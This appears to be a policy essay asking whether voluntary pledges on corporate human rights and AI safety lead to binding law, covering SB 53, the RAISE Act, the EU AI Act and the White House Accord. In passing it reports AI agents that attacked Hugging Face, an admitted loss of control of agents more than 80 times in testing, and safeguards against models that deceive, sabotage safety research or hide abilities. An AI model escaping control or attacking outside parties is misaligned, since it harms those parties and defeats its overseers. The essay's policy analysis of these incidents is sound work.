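Germany came close to running a proper test of whether voluntary pledges lead to binding law. In 2016 its government asked companies to carry out human rights due diligence voluntarily, and set a target for at least half of those with more than 500 employees to be doing so by 2020. The governing parties agreed in 2018 to legislate if companies fell short. When the government surveyed companies in 2020, only 13–17% of those that gave usable answers met the standard. Parliament passed a supply-chain law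 in 2021, with fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for the largest companies.

Germany's voluntary period led to a law because the government had said in advance what would count as failure, and then measured it. Dozens of companies, including the coffee retailer Tchibo, publicly supported a law, while the main employers' associations fought it and helped keep a new right for victims to sue out of the law.

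France legislated earlier, in 2017, mainly in response to the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people. Its duty of vigilance law requires the largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment, including harm by their suppliers. The law took much of its content from the UN Guiding Principles, which left its duties too imprecise for the state to punish breaches, so France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines. Courts can still order a company to improve its plan, and victims can sue.

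The EU followed with a due diligence directive in 2024, 13 years after the UN endorsed the Guiding Principles. It covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Within a year, the European Commission proposed to narrow it, and the EU adopted the changes in February 2026. The directive now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It no longer creates EU-wide rules on victims' right to sue, and it won't apply until July 2029. Germany's government has also moved to abolish the reporting duty in its own law.

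Companies that had accepted the Guiding Principles lobbied both for and against the directive. Mars, Nestlé and Unilever were among those that asked the Commission in January 2025 not to reopen it. That October the chief executives of TotalEnergies and Siemens, writing on behalf of 46 companies, asked the French and German leaders to abolish it. A company's pledge is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will support a law that makes the pledge compulsory. Companies that have already paid for due diligence may want their competitors to pay too, but they may also prefer a promise they can interpret themselves.

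### What the first Digital Services Act audits found

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to making GNI's method compulsory. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could harm users' fundamental rights, among other risks, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must then pay for an independent audit of their compliance. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

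Companies published the first audits in November 2024. For each legal duty, an auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Several companies received negative conclusions on some duties in the first round, whereas GNI's board has not failed a company in any of its 30 decisions. This is probably because the auditors had to reach a separate conclusion on each duty, while GNI's board makes one overall judgement about good faith. The way auditors are hired can't explain the difference, since companies choose and pay them under both systems.

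The audits were less useful for judging whether a platform had done enough about the risks it found, which is the most important question. The act requires "reasonable" measures, and EU rules have companies give auditors the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. An auditor with no better benchmark may end up using the company's. The Commission has also relied on its own investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included a misleading verification badge, in a case it had opened before the first audits began.

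### How California made safety frameworks binding

AI law has moved much faster. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks in May 2024, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law based on the same idea 16 months later. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirement, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), is that a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. Because of the word "implement", a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it breaks the law.

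The law also protects employees who tell the attorney general about a violation or a catastrophic danger, which fixes part of the problem that former OpenAI staff raised in 2024. Voluntary frameworks made the law easier to write. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, partly because it feared competition would otherwise push companies to cut back their own safety programmes.

But SB 53 leaves out much of what was missing from the pledges. It was a second attempt, after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements that a company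 made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

In August 2025, OpenAI lobbied for an exemption resembling the one in Smith's 2011 bill. It asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a year later the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, because the July attack on Hugging Face had fallen outside the law's disclosure rules. The attack seems to have done more to change OpenAI's position than three years of pledges had.

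### The complaints against OpenAI

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have these safeguards in place at release.

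OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

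The Midas Project's second set of allegations, in September, is harder to answer. In May OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework doesn't cover loss of control.

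OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute is about whether it had promised to publish them. Anyone can still check whether the model reports list a tier, whereas the February dispute depended on how to read a sentence.

Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but his two claims were for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times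 during testing.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta's first claim could make safety pledges enforceable even where no AI law exists, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. Federal regulators have enforced privacy promises on similar grounds. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. Four nonprofits are now suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California statute Bonta cites, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair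 Competition Law* (2026). The first four companies and SpaceX's AI business had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other states have built on California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to SB 53. New York kept a tighter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which California had dropped. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California has since set up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. California could therefore add an audit requirement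 fairly easily.

The EU combines a law with a voluntary code. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers adopt a safety framework, test their models, get outside evaluations and report incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show compliance another way.

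Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new for anyone to know how firmly the Commission will use them. But the code already appears to influence what companies write, since OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four risk categories that the code sets out for developers to assess.

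The EU example only partly supports the defenders' view. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the joint AI pledges, so the pledges didn't cause it, but they did supply much of the code's detail.

### Why enforcing a promise can make it vaguer

When a law punishes companies for breaking promises that they write themselves, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A precise promise is worth making if

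*b* > *q* × *F*

Here *b* is what the precise promise is worth to the company (for example, in customers' trust), *q* is the chance that the company will be punished for breaking it, and *F* is the penalty.

Tougher penalties for breaking a promise can lead developers to make weaker promises. Suppose a developer gains $5 million from promising to complete a list of 40 tests before every release, and sees a 20% chance of a punishable breach. If the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the developer makes the promise. If the penalty is $50 million, the expected penalty is $10 million, and the developer's lawyers will prefer vaguer wording, such as "testing that we consider appropriate". The developer switches to the vague wording once the penalty exceeds $25 million, because the expected penalty is then larger than the $5 million gain.

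A small penalty avoids this problem but deters very little. In the earlier example of a $100 million delay, the developer kept its promise if the chance of getting caught was above 50%. SB 53's maximum penalty raises the cost of getting caught from $200 million to $201 million and lowers that threshold to 49.8%. The original $10 million penalty would have lowered it to 47.6%.

Google did something similar in Europe. It had signed the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, which was due to become part of the Digital Services Act's audit system in July 2025. In January 2025, Axios reported that Google had told the Commission it would withdraw from all of the code's fact-checking commitments before then. Google had other objections to fact-checking, but it chose to withdraw just before auditors would have started checking whether it kept those commitments.

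AI developers can also put their most demanding promises in a voluntary document that no law enforces, separate from the one they write to comply with the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is separate from its Preparedness Framework. The evidence that this separation weakens the legal document is mixed, because OpenAI's legal framework covers loss of control and its voluntary one doesn't.

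Legislators can limit the problem by specifying the minimum a company's framework must contain. French courts have shown how this might work. In December 2023 a Paris court found that the postal company La Poste's risk map described risks so generally that nobody could tell which ones were serious, and ordered the company to write a better one. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2025. An AI law could similarly require every framework to name a test, a result that would trigger safeguards, and a deadline for publishing the actual result. A company could still choose a weak threshold, but outsiders could see that it was weak and whether the company had kept to it.

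### The federal choice of a voluntary accord

The US government instead chose the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026. President Trump promised on the day of the signing never to stifle AI's growth, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

There is only limited evidence that Republican senators blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews on the day of the signing, which would be a striking example of a pledge displacing a law. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills during September, but don't say it happened that day. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) did appear that day, but early in the morning, before the executives had lunch with Trump.

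Congress had already slowed down before the accord existed. On 13 September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). By 16 September the chance of a law before the elections had essentially gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). So the accord probably didn't stop a law that was about to pass. It may still make legislation less likely, because opponents can now ask Congress to wait until the accord has had time to work. The task force's 120 days, for instance, don't end until 12 February 2027.

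The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require developers to publish plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

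For three years, the same package would override state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the package would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state laws, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. If Congress overrode state laws but weakened the federal duties before passing them, developers could have fewer legal duties than they do now.

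Even without a law, the government has some control over developers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority and no published threshold when it asked Anthropic in the spring not to expand access to its Mythos model. The June order to restrict two models used export controls instead. So the alternative to a law may be a mixture of pledges and improvised orders. Companies would then have little idea what the government will demand next, and the public would have no right to insist that it demand anything.

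### What the companies ask for

Most large developers now say they want some kind of law. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the published proposals of five of them:

| Company | Checks before a model's release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block a release | Yes, with measures for independence such as assigning assessors at random |
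| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; no position on whether it could block a release | Yes, in every state law |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yes, every year, at first on whether the company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | A licence from a new regulator | Outside testing as part of licensing |
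| Meta | No review before release; the government gets partly trained models and technical staff | Not mentioned |

These proposals count against the simplest version of the delay hypothesis, in which companies that signed pledges oppose every law. Anthropic asks for a regulator that could stop Anthropic's releases, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strict as its proposal. Google's proposed audits would mostly hold a developer to what it already says it does, so they have the weakness described above.

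Companies also have selfish reasons to want a law. A rule binding on all companies removes the advantage a competitor gains by being careless, and small companies may find it harder to afford. It would also reduce the legal risk of slowing down together. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A developer would have a much better defence if a statute required it to delay a model.

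A company also risks little by publicly supporting a law that is unlikely to pass. OpenAI supported regulation in general terms for years and still opposed SB 53. A company's actions on a particular clause shortly before a vote are more useful evidence than its general statements.

### What would distinguish the two hypotheses

The FRONTIER Act is the best available test of whether the accord leads to binding law or delays it. Before each vote, researchers could record which signatories support the audit requirement and the power to suspend development, and which ask for weaker wording. They could also count how often lobbyists and legislators cite the accord as a model for the law, and how often they cite it as a reason to wait. The pessimists will have a strong case if the final text exempts companies that signed the accord, and the defenders will have one if it turns the accord's four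 layers of control into legal duties and adds an audit standard and penalties.

New voluntary bodies could provide similar evidence. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* mentions a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Those who think pledges lead to binding law should expect the body's standards to appear in legislation, while those who think pledges delay it should expect companies to start describing the body as a substitute for a regulator soon after it opens.

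Another approach is to compare topics on which companies have promised a lot with topics on which they have promised little. If pledges lead to binding law, the first group should get stricter laws sooner. One example from California points the other way. In September 2026 the state required outside child-safety audits for companion chatbots, which the joint AI pledges barely mention, but its law on frontier safety, the main subject of those pledges, still has no audit requirement. One pair of laws is weak evidence, because voters care intensely about children and companies may have lobbied harder over frontier models. With 20 or 30 such pairs from different states and countries, researchers could begin to separate the effect of the pledges from the effect of public anger.

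Disasters speed up laws whether or not companies have made pledges, so the timing of laws has to be interpreted carefully. France legislated after Rana Plaza, and OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The most informative cases are pledges that run to completion without a disaster. Germany's pledge did, and it led to a law because the government had set a deadline and a pass mark. The White House Accord has deadlines for setting up controls, but the government hasn't said what result would lead it to legislate.
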